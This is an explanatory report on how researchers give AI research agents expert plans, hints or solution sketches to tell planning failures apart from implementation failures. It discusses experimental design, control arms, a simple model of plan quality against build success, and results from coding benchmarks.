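# Giving AI research agents expert plans or hints to separate planning from implementation

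## Planning and implementation in AI research agents

A research agent is a language model that works on a research task by running code, reading the results and trying again. So far most of these tasks come from machine learning, such as making a model train faster or answer more test questions correctly. The model runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools (a command line, a file editor, access to graphics processors), a memory of earlier attempts and a procedure for searching among them. As Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Research Preference Models*, the same scaffold can run with different models. A model can also run in different scaffolds, so an agent's score depends on both.

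An agent may do badly because it planned badly, choosing a poor approach, or because it chose a good approach but failed at implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code that carries out the plan. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the agent part of the answer, such as a plan from a human expert, and measuring how its score changes.

### One agent, one problem

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes notes and commands from four agents at work, each a copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 with its own eight graphics processors. Their goal, stated in one sentence that named no method, was to raise Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six tests as high as possible. Qwen3-4B-Base is a small language model trained on a large amount of text but not trained further as an assistant. The tests cover mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, general knowledge,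 following instructions and acting step by step in a text game.

One of the four agents, Agent 3, began by assembling about 600,000 worked examples, mostly from public collections, and training the model to imitate them. By the tenth hour, the model had scored 49.7 out of 100. To find out where it was losing points, the agent examined the answers that had reached the length limit. On the logic puzzles, 58% of answers had reached it, and 238 of those 292 repeated the same passage until they were cut off. The model correctly solved 71% of the puzzles it finished.

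A good part of the loss came from the model getting stuck in loops. Agent 3 turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each problem several times and training strengthens whatever led to the better answers. After 25 steps, the agent found that loops were as common as before. It worked out that the model loops when it always picks the most probable next word, as it does on five of the six tests. During training the model picked words with some randomness and rarely looped, so there were almost no loops for training to penalize. The agent found the code that controls the randomness in the training library, wrote an addition that switches it off for about a quarter of the practice answers, changed the mix of practice problems, stopped the old job and started a new one. About three hours later, the loops in the agent's own check had dropped from 86 to 18. The model scored 57.3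 on the next full test.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls one turn of this cycle a trial. Each trial consists of a hypothesis, an edit to the code, a measurement by an evaluator the agent does not control, and feedback that shapes the next hypothesis. In this set-up, as in Agent 3's, people start the search but do not choose any of the trials.

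### The levels of decision

Zhou and colleagues chose the problem for Agent 3, as researchers do in nearly all experiments of this kind. Every decision below that level can be left to the agent. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public project that many later set-ups copy, the agent edits a single file, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks one number, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. The person writes only a file of instructions. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives the wording of one such task. The task fixes the number to minimize (a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text), the five-minute training time and the one editable file. It leaves open the model's architecture, its size, its optimizer, the amount of text per training step and more.

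The level below the problem is the approach, which for Agent 3 was imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The next level is choosing which experiment to run next. This includes interpreting results, since what an agent concludes from one run determines the next. Stopping the first reinforcement learning job at step 25 was a decision at this level. The lowest level is implementation, which here meant searching through the training library and writing the few lines that changed the randomness.

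The scaffold sometimes chooses the next experiment instead of the model. *AIRA_2* (2026) divides a research agent into a search policy, which picks the earlier attempt to build on, and a set of operators, which turn that attempt into a new one. In the scaffold that Foster and colleagues started from, the policy is a fixed rule, "always build on the attempt with the best validation score", and the operators are three prompts named Draft, Improve and Debug. A model in that scaffold cannot return to a promising attempt that scored second best, however good its judgement. Agent 3 had no such rule. An agent's apparently poor judgement about experiments can therefore come from its scaffold.

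Other sources distinguish fewer levels. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates implementation from "research taste", which in that paper covers choosing problems, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the levels as stages of a career. A new employee fixes an export button reported as broken, a more experienced one designs an investigation into why the network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

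None of these distinctions is sharp. Agent 3's approach was to use reinforcement learning, but this did not reduce the loops unless the randomness was switched off for a quarter of the answers, which looks like a detail of the code. Anyone who writes a plan for an agent has to decide whether to include such details.

### What a hint takes over

A hint is anything that people supply to the agent from outside about how to solve the task. Hints come in three strengths, and the NanoGPT speedrun gives an example of each. This is a public competition to train a copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on one machine with eight graphics processors. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned its successive records into tasks for agents. Take the moment when the record stood at 31.4 minutes. The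 next record, 24.9 minutes, came from a new optimizer called Muon. (An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.)

A direction is a broad approach to try, with the method left open, such as "Look for a better optimizer."

A plan describes a specific method and the steps to carry it out. An engineer might write: "Keep the current optimizer for the word embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers. For all other weights, use plain gradient descent with momentum. Try three step sizes on short runs, then do a full run with the best." A plan doesn't have to be tested or guaranteed to work, and many engineers would expect this one to fail.

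A solution sketch is a plan taken from a solution known to work. For this task, it would describe Muon, an optimizer that keeps a running average of recent gradients for each weight matrix inside the network's layers, rescales that average to be about equally large in every direction, and then applies it as the update. The plan would leave the embeddings to the old optimizer.

| Decision | No hint | Direction | Plan | Solution sketch |
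|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which problem | people | people | people | people |
| Which broad approach | agent | hint | hint | hint |
| Which method, in which steps | agent | agent | hint | hint |
| Which experiment next | agent | agent | agent, within the plan | agent, within the sketch |
| How to code, debug and run it | agent | agent | agent | agent |

A failed run means something different for the untested plan than for the sketch of Muon, although the two look alike in the table. If the agent follows the plan and the model trains no faster, the plan may be wrong. A correct version of Muon has already reduced training time on the same task, so if the agent follows the sketch and gets no speedup, the fault lies in its code, its settings or the wording of the sketch. An agent that knows the sketched method has already worked also has a reason to keep debugging after a bad first run.

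The bottom row is slightly oversimplified, because more detailed hints also include more of the implementation. Some of the hints that Zhao and colleagues prepared are in pseudocode, an outline of a program written partly in English. One of them, for an earlier record, describes how to split two vectors into halves, rotate the parts and join them again, which is a fair share of the programming.

### Why one score cannot show which level failed

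Suppose three agents each spend a day on the 31.4-minute script, and each returns a script that still takes 31.4 minutes. The first spent the day adjusting settings that could not make it any faster. The second thought of something similar to Muon, made a mistake in the matrix arithmetic, saw training get slower and dropped the idea. The third had the right idea and correct code but kept the old optimizer's step size, so the gain never appeared. An end-to-end score measures only the combined result of all the levels, so all three agents get the same score.

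A success rate alone does not show whether an agent's failures come from planning or implementation. As a simplification, suppose an agent picks a workable approach with probability p and implements a workable approach correctly with probability q, so that it succeeds with probability p × q. A 20% success rate could come from an agent that always chooses well but fails at implementation four times in five, or from one that always implements correctly but chooses well one time in five. Averaging over more runs would estimate the 20% more precisely but would not separate p from q.

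In practice, planning and implementation also affect each other. A bug that raises no error message can make a good idea look bad, and the agent then plans its next ten experiments around a false conclusion. An agent that cannot handle complicated code may also keep to unambitious ideas, which an observer will attribute to a lack of imagination. Agent 3 came close to making the first mistake. After 25 steps, its check under the tests' own conditions showed no fewer loops and mixed scores, and an agent that looked only at the scores might have concluded that reinforcement learning did not work. Agent 3 found the cause because it read the answers. Zhou and colleagues remark that the scores alone would not have revealed it.

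Jaffe and Sherburn criticize existing benchmarks because they "entangle taste with implementation". In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues object that a single agent conflates proposing ideas with coding skill, and they give the two jobs to separate models.

How people can best help depends on whether agents struggle more with planning or with implementation. If agents can build what is described to them but choose ideas badly, a few experienced researchers could each supply ideas to many agents. One Anthropic employee describes the division of labour in 2026 in roughly those terms, saying that "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement" them. If agents have sensible ideas but implement them badly, more ideas from people would be wasted, and the effort should go into engineering, such as better tools, cleaner starting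 code, and someone to fix what breaks. Agents may also need neither kind of help, at least on problems with a clear score. Research groups are already taking different approaches. Zhang and colleagues built a model that only proposes ideas. Zhou and colleagues built a system that runs and records experiments, because they think that as agents become more intelligent, the difficulty moves from having plausible ideas to executing and checking them.

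### Baseline, reference score and gap closed

A raw score means little to someone who does not know the task. Is 28.8 minutes good? Researchers therefore place it between two fixed points. The baseline score is what a weak starting point achieves, often the code that the agent receives. The reference score is one that a strong solution has reached, usually an expert's or the best published one. The gap closed is the share of the distance between them that a run covers:

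gap closed = (run − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

In the speedrun task, the baseline is 31.4 minutes and the reference record is 24.9, so the gap is 6.5 minutes. A hypothetical agent that cuts the time to 28.8 minutes saves 2.6 minutes and closes 40% of the gap. An agent that reaches 23.6 minutes beats the record and closes 120%. If an agent's changes slow training to 32.7 minutes, the figure is −20%. The formula works whether high or low scores are better, because the signs cancel. Zhao and colleagues use this measure and call it "fraction of speedup recovered".

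The percentage depends heavily on the end points. The same 28.8-minute run closes 81% of the gap to the same record if the gap is measured from the competition's original 45-minute script instead. The end points also vary a good deal between papers, so 60% in one is not comparable with 60% in another. Jaffe and Sherburn set zero at a deliberately naive solution and one at the best human attempt on the task, while Zhang and colleagues use the worst and best human entries in an online contest. On AIRS-Bench, the set of tasks that Foster and colleagues use, zero is the worst score that any agent obtained and one is the best published result. Scores there are first put through a logarithm that gives more weight to progress close to a perfect score.

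The rule for scoring failed runs also matters for separating planning from implementation. AIRS-Bench counts a run without a valid answer as zero. Zhang and colleagues average three runs per task and leave out the invalid ones, unless all three fail. An agent with excellent ideas whose code crashes two times in three would look poor under the AIRS-Bench rule and excellent under Zhang and colleagues' rule. Zhang and colleagues also raise every negative score to zero, as do Jaffe and Sherburn in their measure of final performance. This does little harm when ranking agents, but in a test of hints it can hide cases where the hint left the agent worse off than if it had changed nothing.

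## How the experiment works and how to read its result

In the basic experiment, a researcher runs the same agent on the same task with and without a hint. The rise is the hinted score minus the unhinted score. Suppose an agent working alone closes 15% of the gap between the 31.4-minute speedrun script and the next record, and closes 40% after reading a sketch of Muon. The rise is 25 percentage points. It depends on both how good the hint is and how well the agent can use it, and the researcher cannot separate the two effects from a single rise.

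### The basic comparison

The hinted and unhinted runs should use the same model, scaffold, starting code and budget, so that they differ only in the hint. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), for instance, allowed its main agent 12 hours and $10 of model usage per task. Such a budget excludes whatever the hint's writer spent. A solution sketch in particular relies on experiments that someone else has already run.

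The timing of the hint matters too. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes a tool that lets an agent ask for a hint in exchange for a lower score. For their comparison, the researchers disabled the tool in the unhinted runs and used it right after the task description in the hinted ones. If the agents had decided when to ask, those already in trouble would probably have asked most often, and the hinted runs would have looked worse for that reason alone.

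The unhinted agent must also have no other source for the hint. Many tasks come from published papers, which an agent with web access could look up. Garikaparthi and colleagues deleted each paper's method from the code, limited web searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses. These steps can't remove what a model learned in training. A model that remembers the published solution has the hint in both the hinted and unhinted runs, so the rise from adding the hint is smaller and the agent looks like a good planner.

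The researcher then repeats everything, because the same agent gets different results on the same task. Models choose their words with some randomness, and one early choice can change the direction of a day's work. Researchers call each repeat a seed, after the number that starts a random-number generator. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) had four models repair software bugs with and without a standard plan. At first, 96 repairs across the four models succeeded only without the plan, which made the plan look harmful in those cases. When they repeated the runs, that result held for only 31 of the 96.

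The number of repeats needed depends on how much scores vary from run to run. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error of the rise with n runs in each arm is 20 × √(2/n). Three runs per arm give a standard error of about 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 32 runs per arm, which is a lot when each run lasts a day. Researchers therefore often spread their runs over many tasks and calculate the rise within each task before averaging, so that differences in task difficulty cancel.

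A large effect can be detected with fewer runs. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent in a simulation buys parts and gets lamps made. A hint about where to buy the parts and who can wire them raised one model's average from 1.0 lamps to 9.2. Even with only five seeds, the 95% intervals do not overlap (0.0 to 2.6 without the hint, 7.4 to 11.2 with it).

Both arms' scores also need to be summarized in the same way. Garikaparthi and colleagues list one hinted score per task next to three unhinted runs. Their hinted average, 0.53 of the published methods' scores, is higher than the average unhinted run (0.39) but lower than the best of three (0.76). The hint therefore looks helpful against the average and harmful against the best of three, but the second comparison gives the unhinted agent three tries and the hinted agent one.

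Garikaparthi and colleagues also give a simple rule for reading the result. If the hint raises the score a lot, the agent's main problem was probably choosing an idea. If the score stays about the same, the problem was probably execution. This is a reasonable first guess, but either conclusion can be wrong.

### Control arms

Besides changing the agent's approach, an expert's plan makes the prompt longer and gives the agent a list of steps to work through. Either of these might help or hurt regardless of what the steps are, so the experiment uses extra arms to separate their effects from that of the plan's content.

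| What the agent gets | What the arm helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Filler text as long as the expert's plan | Whether the plan's content matters, or just the extra text |
| A plan the agent wrote itself earlier | Whether the expert's ideas matter, or just having a written plan |
| Another model's plan, equally long and detailed | Whether the plan has to come from an expert |
| A plausible plan that does not work | Whether the agent follows plans at all |
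| Working code for its own plan | How much the agent loses in implementation |

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used filler text and the agent's own plan as controls, but tested customer service rather than research. Their agents handled simulated requests to an online shop, such as returns and order changes. Each model worked with no plan, with a handwritten plan for the task, with scrambled words from the shop's policy cut to the same length, and with a plan of its own. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the handwritten plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points compared with the scrambled words (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The scrambled words raised it by 1.9 points compared with no plan, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the plans' content.

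Scrambled words are a weak control because no agent could follow them. A stricter control is readable text that gives no useful guidance. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) uses two such controls for short notes that predict an action's result. One replaces each note with a generic sentence of the same length, and the other swaps notes between actions, so each note is plausible but describes the wrong action. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) adds paraphrases as another control needed to isolate a plan's content.

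Writing a plan may help an agent even if the plan contains nothing new. Zhang, Xu and Chen tested four models. One of them, qwen-turbo, scored 13.3 points higher with handwritten plans than with scrambled words, and 17.0 points higher with its own plans, so its gain from the handwritten plans isn't evidence that the human had better ideas. The other three models did somewhat worse with their own plans than with the handwritten ones, but those differences could be due to chance.

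*CodeTaste* (2026), which tests agents on restructuring large software projects, includes a variation in which a model writes five different plans and a judge that has seen the human developers' solution picks the closest one. If agents do much better with the chosen plan than when the model writes only one, the model can think of the right approach but has trouble picking it out.

Comparing the expert's plan with one from another model also guards against the mistake of crediting the expert's knowledge for a gain that came from the plan's detail. Expert plans can be long and specific, and the detail alone may save an agent hours. If an equally detailed plan from another model helps as much, the agent needed a detailed plan that any competent author could have written. In practice, it is often unclear whether a person or a model should count as the author. Zhao and colleagues, for example,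 had DeepSeek-R1 draft the speedrun hints, which people then checked and corrected. What the author had seen also matters, because an author who has seen the answer may write a sketch of the solution instead of a plan. Zhang, Xu and Chen point out that they have no record of what their plans' author knew.

The wrong plan tests whether the agent follows plans at all. If a good plan doesn't change the result, the agent may have ignored it, and a wrong plan that does no harm would support that explanation. The evidence so far suggests that agents accept guidance too readily. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) builds tasks around a plausible but false explanation of the problem, because software-repair agents often accept such explanations from users. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a model-written plan that led an agent to pursue a nonexistent bug.

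An incomplete plan can also do harm. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B answered 55.4% of one set of planning questions correctly by itself, 36.9% when given part of the relevant information, and 70.0% when given all of it. The standard plan in Liu and colleagues' experiments had four steps: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. Overall, deleting one step hurt performance more than deleting the whole plan.

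Some of that damage came from malformed commands that ended runs early and had little to do with strategy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote such commands in 349 cases when the plan lacked the step about reproducing the bug, and in 413 cases when the plan gained a harmless final step, a summary of the changes. An experiment that tests only one wording of a hint could mistake this kind of failure for an effect of the advice. Liu and colleagues also found that repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, so an agent may lose track of a hint given only once, at the start of a long run.

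### A plan's worth and the chance of building it

Multiplying p by q, as before, treats every approach as either workable or useless, but real plans vary in quality. The following model allows for that. It is only an illustration and does not come from any of the studies.

Let V be the score that a plan would earn if somebody carried it out correctly, and let q be the chance that the agent does so. A failed attempt scores zero, so the agent's average score is V × q. Write a for the agent's own plan and e for the expert's. Then

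rise = V_e·q_e − V_a·q_a = (V_e − V_a)·q_e − V_a·(q_a − q_e)

The term (V_e − V_a)·q_e is the gain from the better direction, weighted by how often the agent manages to implement the expert's plan. The term V_a·(q_a − q_e) is the loss from switching to a plan that the agent finds harder to implement than its own.

In a hypothetical example, an agent's own plans are worth 40 points, and it implements them correctly 60% of the time. An expert offers it a plan worth 80 points.

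| Plan | Worth (V) | Chance of building it (q) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 40 | 0.6 | 24 |
| The expert's, if equally easy to build | 80 | 0.6 | 48 |
| The expert's, if much harder to build | 80 | 0.17 | 13.6 |

If the expert's plan is as easy to build as the agent's own, the better direction adds 40 × 0.6 = 24 points, switching plans loses none, and the score doubles. If the agent can build the expert's plan only 17% of the time, the better direction adds 40 × 0.17 = 6.8 points but switching loses 40 × 0.43 = 17.2, so the score falls by 10.4 points even though the new plan is twice as good. The score stays the same when q_e is 0.3. In general, the hint helps if the plan's quality rises by a larger factor than the agent's chance of building it falls.

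Such a drop in q is plausible because agents probably favour plans that use tools they know, and an expert has no reason to favour those tools. The 13.6 is based on a real case in which Wu and colleagues gave an agent the reference method and its average fell from 24.01 to 13.88, on a scale where the reference solution scores about 80. They attribute the drop to the agent's coding. The figures of 40, 0.6 and 0.17 are invented, and others would fit the two averages equally well.

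The expert's plan can also be easier for the agent to implement than its own. Suppose the expert's plan is worth 40, the same as the agent's, but is laid out so clearly that the agent builds it 90% of the time. The score rises from 24 to 36. A reader applying Garikaparthi and colleagues' rule would attribute the rise to a better idea, even though the hint only made the coding easier. This mistake is especially likely with pseudocode and other detailed hints.

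Agents with the same score can respond quite differently to a hint, as the model would suggest. Two of the language models that Zhang, Xu and Chen tested had similar success rates without a plan, 11.6% for kimi-32k and 10.2% for qwen-turbo. Compared with scrambled words, the handwritten plans raised qwen-turbo's success rate by 13.3 percentage points and lowered kimi-32k's by 1.5. These figures are rough because each model had only 60 to 70 pairs.

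### Reading a large or small rise

The rise in score is easier to interpret alongside the hinted score. An agent that goes from 5 to 30 and one that goes from 70 to 95 both improve by 25 points, but only the second comes close to a reference score of 100.

| | Hinted score near the reference | Hinted score far below the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Large rise | The agent can build a good plan when it has one. Alone, it chose a worse plan or one it could not build. | The hint helped, but the agent builds the plan only some of the time, or the plan is mediocre. |
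| Small rise | The agent does about as well alone. On this task it needs little help with planning. | The agent cannot build the plan, or the plan is no better than its own. |

A fall in score can usually be interpreted in the same way as the small rises on the right. It can also occur near the reference score if the agent's own plan was better than the expert's.

Small rises are the hardest to interpret. In the V × q model, at least three different situations produce a rise of exactly 2.4 points:

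| Situation | Agent's plan (V × q) | Expert's plan (V × q) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent already plans well | 76 × 0.6 = 45.6 | 80 × 0.6 = 48 | 2.4 |
| The agent cannot reliably build the expert's plan | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 80 × 0.33 = 26.4 | 2.4 |
| The hint is hardly better than the agent's idea | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 44 × 0.6 = 26.4 | 2.4 |

Under Garikaparthi and colleagues' rule, execution is at fault in all three situations, but this is clearly right only for the agent that cannot build the plan. High scores identify the agent that already plans well. The other two situations have the same averages, 24 in one arm and 26.4 in the other, so the averages cannot distinguish them. Individual runs might, because a successful hinted run scores 80 in one situation and 44 in the other, but that difference is harder to see if half-working attempts earn partial scores.

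A more direct check is to have a competent engineer carry out the expert's plan. If the engineer scores 80, the plan was good and the agent failed to build it, whereas a score of 44 means the plan was poor. A solution sketch doesn't need this check, as long as the solution works in the agent's version of the task. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this by putting each deleted method back into the task's code and confirming that it came close to the published score. Reading the agent's code also shows whether the agent built the suggested method, a broken version of it or something else.

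A hint may also add nothing because the agent would have done the same thing without it. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) demonstrates this with customer-service agents that have to look up two records, A and B, in either order. The researchers wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which record came first. The model gpt-5.6-luna started with A 84.9% of the time without a plan, 90.9% with a plan that put A first, and 0.3% with a plan that put B first. The model followed whichever plan it got, but the A-first plan appeared to have almost no influence because it matched what the model usually did anyway.

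The habit depended on the order of the records. When Li and colleagues reversed that order in a separate test on the shop tasks, the share of plan-free runs that started with the same record fell from 96.7% to zero. Following a plan did not guarantee success. Over 1,080 complete tasks, plans changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points, depending on the model, the type of task and the plan.

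For research agents, how to interpret the rise depends on what the agent tried in the unhinted runs. If most of those runs already used the expert's approach, the experiment barely tests whether the agent can use advice. A second hint that suggests a different approach would test this.

### The opposite test

Even if the agent's results rise a lot and every control arm confirms that the expert's ideas caused the rise, planning may not be the binding limitation, meaning the ability whose improvement would raise the results most. The experiment improves only the agent's planning, so it doesn't measure how much the results would rise with better implementation. Comparing the two also requires the opposite test, in which the agent keeps its own plan and someone supplies working code for it.

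Suppose an agent's plans are worth 40 points and it builds any plan correctly 40% of the time, so it scores 16 on average. An expert's plan worth 80 would raise the score to 32, a gain of 16 points, while working code for the agent's own plan would raise it to 40, a gain of 24. Implementation is therefore the larger limitation, but a researcher who tested only the expert's plan would probably conclude that planning was the problem. The order is reversed for the earlier agent, whose q is 0.6. The expert's plan adds 24 points and working code adds 16. When both plans are equally easy to build, the expert's plan multiplies the score by V_e/V_a and working code multiplies it by 1/q, so the larger factor indicates the larger limitation.

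The two gains do not add up to the gain from having both. For the agent with a q of 0.6:

| | Agent's own coding | Working code supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan | 24 | 40 |
| Expert's plan | 48 | 80 |

The separate gains of 24 and 16 points sum to 40, but the expert's plan and working code together add 56. The extra 16 points appear because a better plan helps more when the agent can always build it. A statement such as "planning accounts for 60% of the shortfall" therefore has no clear meaning, since part of the shortfall disappears only when both abilities improve. The effect is even stronger when the expert's plan is hard to build. With a q_e of 0.17, the plan alone lowers the agent's score by 10.4 points, but the same plan adds 40 points once somebody supplies the code.

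The comparison is also uneven, because working code is a perfect implementation, while an expert's plan is only a good plan and a better one might exist. The two tests therefore show which of these two specific kinds of help is worth more, which is usually what a laboratory wants to know when deciding where to assign its people.

The opposite test is awkward to run because somebody has to write correct code for every plan the agent proposes, perhaps dozens, without improving any of them. A good engineer will tend to fix a mediocre plan without mentioning it. Having a coding agent implement the plans saves much of that labour, but poor implementation can again hide a good plan. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the agent executing a model's ideas was not capable enough to get many promising ones running, so their scores understated how good the ideas were.

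Jaffe and Sherburn come close to the opposite test by having one fixed coding agent build every planner's experiments, which makes the plans comparable. But q stays below 1, so this setup alone can't show how much perfect implementation would add. A simple way to estimate this roughly is to keep the planner, replace the coding agent with a stronger one and measure how much the score changes.

### Final score and time saved

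So far we have assumed that the agent makes one attempt, but most research agents make many and are scored on the best one. With enough attempts, an agent may find the expert's approach without the hint. The hint then raises the final score less, even though it was valuable.

Suppose only one approach works on a task. An agent without a hint picks that approach in 10% of its attempts and implements it correctly in 60% of those, so it succeeds in 6% of its attempts overall. An agent with the hint always uses the right approach, so it succeeds in 60% of its attempts.

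| Attempts allowed | Success without the hint | Success with the hint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 60% | 54 points |
| 3 | 17% | 94% | 77 points |
| 10 | 46% | almost 100% | 54 points |
| 50 | 95% | almost 100% | 5 points |

The hint cuts the average number of attempts the agent needs to succeed from about 17 to fewer than two, however many attempts the researcher allows. But it raises the success rate by 77 points when the agent gets three attempts and by only 5 points when it gets fifty. A researcher who tests only the long runs might wrongly conclude that this agent has no trouble with planning.

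The table assumes that the agent can recognize a success and that each attempt is independent of the others. In practice, attempts are often not independent. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on one task and found the same basic recipe in all of them. If an agent never thinks of the right approach, extra attempts do not help, and the rise stays large no matter how long the run is.

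Jaffe and Sherburn developed a way to measure time saved when comparing models with human experts, and it works equally well for hints. It takes the final score of the lower-scoring run and finds when the better run first reached that score. Suppose an unhinted run ends at 60 points after 40 hours, and a hinted run passes 60 after 10 hours and finishes at 65. The hint raised the final score by only 5 points but made the agent four times as fast. However, this measure ignores whatever the better run gains after passing the lower score, so the hint would still count as making the agent four times as fast if the hinted run had finished at 95.

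The two measures can give very different rates of progress. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the speed of the leading models relative to experts has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

Longer runs can also shrink a fall in score, because an agent that has spent three hours failing to build an expert's plan can give up and return to its own idea. In the V × q example, its score would then recover from 13.6 towards 24, minus whatever it could have gained in the lost hours. An agent told to follow the plan can't switch back, so the result depends partly on whether the researcher presented the hint as an order or a suggestion.

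## Early tests with solution sketches in programming and scientific coding

Researchers can turn solutions to past programming contest problems into solution sketches. A contest problem asks for a short program that gives the right output on hidden tests within a time limit. Many past problems come with correct programs, and some also have an editorial, in which the problem's author explains the solution in words. Most models in these early tests wrote a program in a single reply and could not run it, so they were not full research agents.

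### Turning correct programs back into sketches

In *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs*, Li, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 hints for 165 problems from the contest website Codeforces. A model wrote the hints by describing correct human-written programs without quoting any code. GPT-3.5 then had ten tries at each problem.

| Hint | Problems solved within ten tries |
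|---|---|
| None | 6.1% |
| Name of the algorithm | 6.1% |
| One-sentence description | 13.9% |
| Short explanation | 23.6% |
| Step-by-step description | 42.4% |

Hints that named an algorithm gave only a general approach, and they didn't help at all. The step-by-step descriptions helped most, but they also contained part of the implementation. One of them includes an instruction to count the negative elements in a list and store the count in h, which is nearly a line of the program in English. None of the hints helped with the hardest problems.

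The hinted runs also had the advantage that each of the ten tries used a description of a different human program. When Li and colleagues used the same one-sentence description for all ten tries, GPT-3.5 solved only 6.7% of the problems. Most of the gain from one-sentence hints therefore came from using ten different descriptions.

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) tested shorter sketches with a newer model in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, a paper better known as PlanSearch, after the search method it proposes. They had GPT-4o make 1,000 attempts at each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and dropped the problems it never solved. A model then turned the passing programs into descriptions of various lengths, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini tried to solve each problem from its description. Even a description of about ten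 tokens (roughly seven words) raised its success rate significantly, and longer descriptions raised it further. Wang and colleagues conclude that, given a correct sketch, the model can write a correct program fairly reliably.

That conclusion applies only to the problems that passed the filter. GPT-4o solves about 61% of LiveCodeBench within 200 attempts, so the filter probably removed around a third of the problems, and these would have been the hardest.

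In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five of its own sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. The success rates of the sketches clustered near 0% and 100%. If random coding mistakes had caused most of the failures, a typical sketch would have led to a mix of passing and failing programs. Wang and colleagues infer that success depends mostly on whether the sketch is correct. The sketches near 100% support this, since the model could clearly code them. A sketch near 0% may be wrong, or it may be correct but one the model consistently fails to code, and the researchers had no independent labels to tell these apart.

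The PlanSearch method builds on this result. The model writes several observations about a problem, combines them into many different plans and codes each one. With 200 attempts per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.0% of LiveCodeBench with PlanSearch and 55.6% without it. But its first attempts were worse with PlanSearch, probably because they were spread over more ideas, including bad ones.

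A sketch could add little to today's best scores on such problems because they are already high. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.52% as of September 2026, although it may use different problems from the PlanSearch paper. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

### Expert explanations of harder problems

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) used editorials by human experts instead of descriptions of programs. Its 83 problems came from seven contests, and each problem had an editorial by someone who had written or tested it. Nineteen models attempted each problem once in each of three conditions: with no editorial, with an editorial the model had written itself, and with the expert's editorial.

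| Model | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

On average, having the models write a plan first made no difference, so the 14.5-point gain came from what the experts wrote. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which gained slightly more from its own editorials than from the experts'.

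The experts' explanations were far from sufficient for most models. GPT-4o, whose programs supplied the sketches for PlanSearch, solved only 13.3% of these problems even when given a correct explanation. On the hardest third of the problems, the average across all models rose from 8.0% to 16.5%. The difference from PlanSearch probably comes largely from the choice of problems, because Hadhoud and colleagues did not remove those that a model had failed to solve. The sketches also differ, since a description of GPT-4o's own program gives a solution that a similar model can probably code, while a contest expert writes for other contestants.

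These results also give rough estimates of p and q, the chances of planning and implementing correctly. If the expert's plan always works, the success rate with it is q, and dividing the unaided success rate by q gives p. For GPT-5, q is 0.83 and p is 0.81, so planning and implementation limit it about equally. For Claude Sonnet 4, q is 0.48 and p is 0.35, so planning is the larger limitation. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a p of 0.54, which looks too high for a model that solves 7.2% of the problems. This is probably because success at planning and success at implementation are not independent. The problems GPT-4o can code are mostly easy ones, which are also easier to plan.

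Reading the plans gives a more direct estimate. A medal-winning contestant checked 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and judged 15 correct and 7 incorrect. Twelve of the correct editorials and none of the incorrect ones led to accepted programs. Of the three failed programs from correct editorials, two were too slow and one crashed. On this small sample, the two models planned correctly 68% of the time and implemented a correct plan 80% of the time.

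When a model fails despite having an expert editorial, Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the failure to implementation. This probably overstates the coding problem, because some expert editorials assume that the reader knows standard contest techniques. The contestant found one of DeepSeek-R1's editorials easier to follow than the official one, although both describe the same idea. The researchers also gave three weaker models editorials written by stronger ones, and some did better with these than with the experts' editorials. Better wording would therefore have prevented some of the failures.

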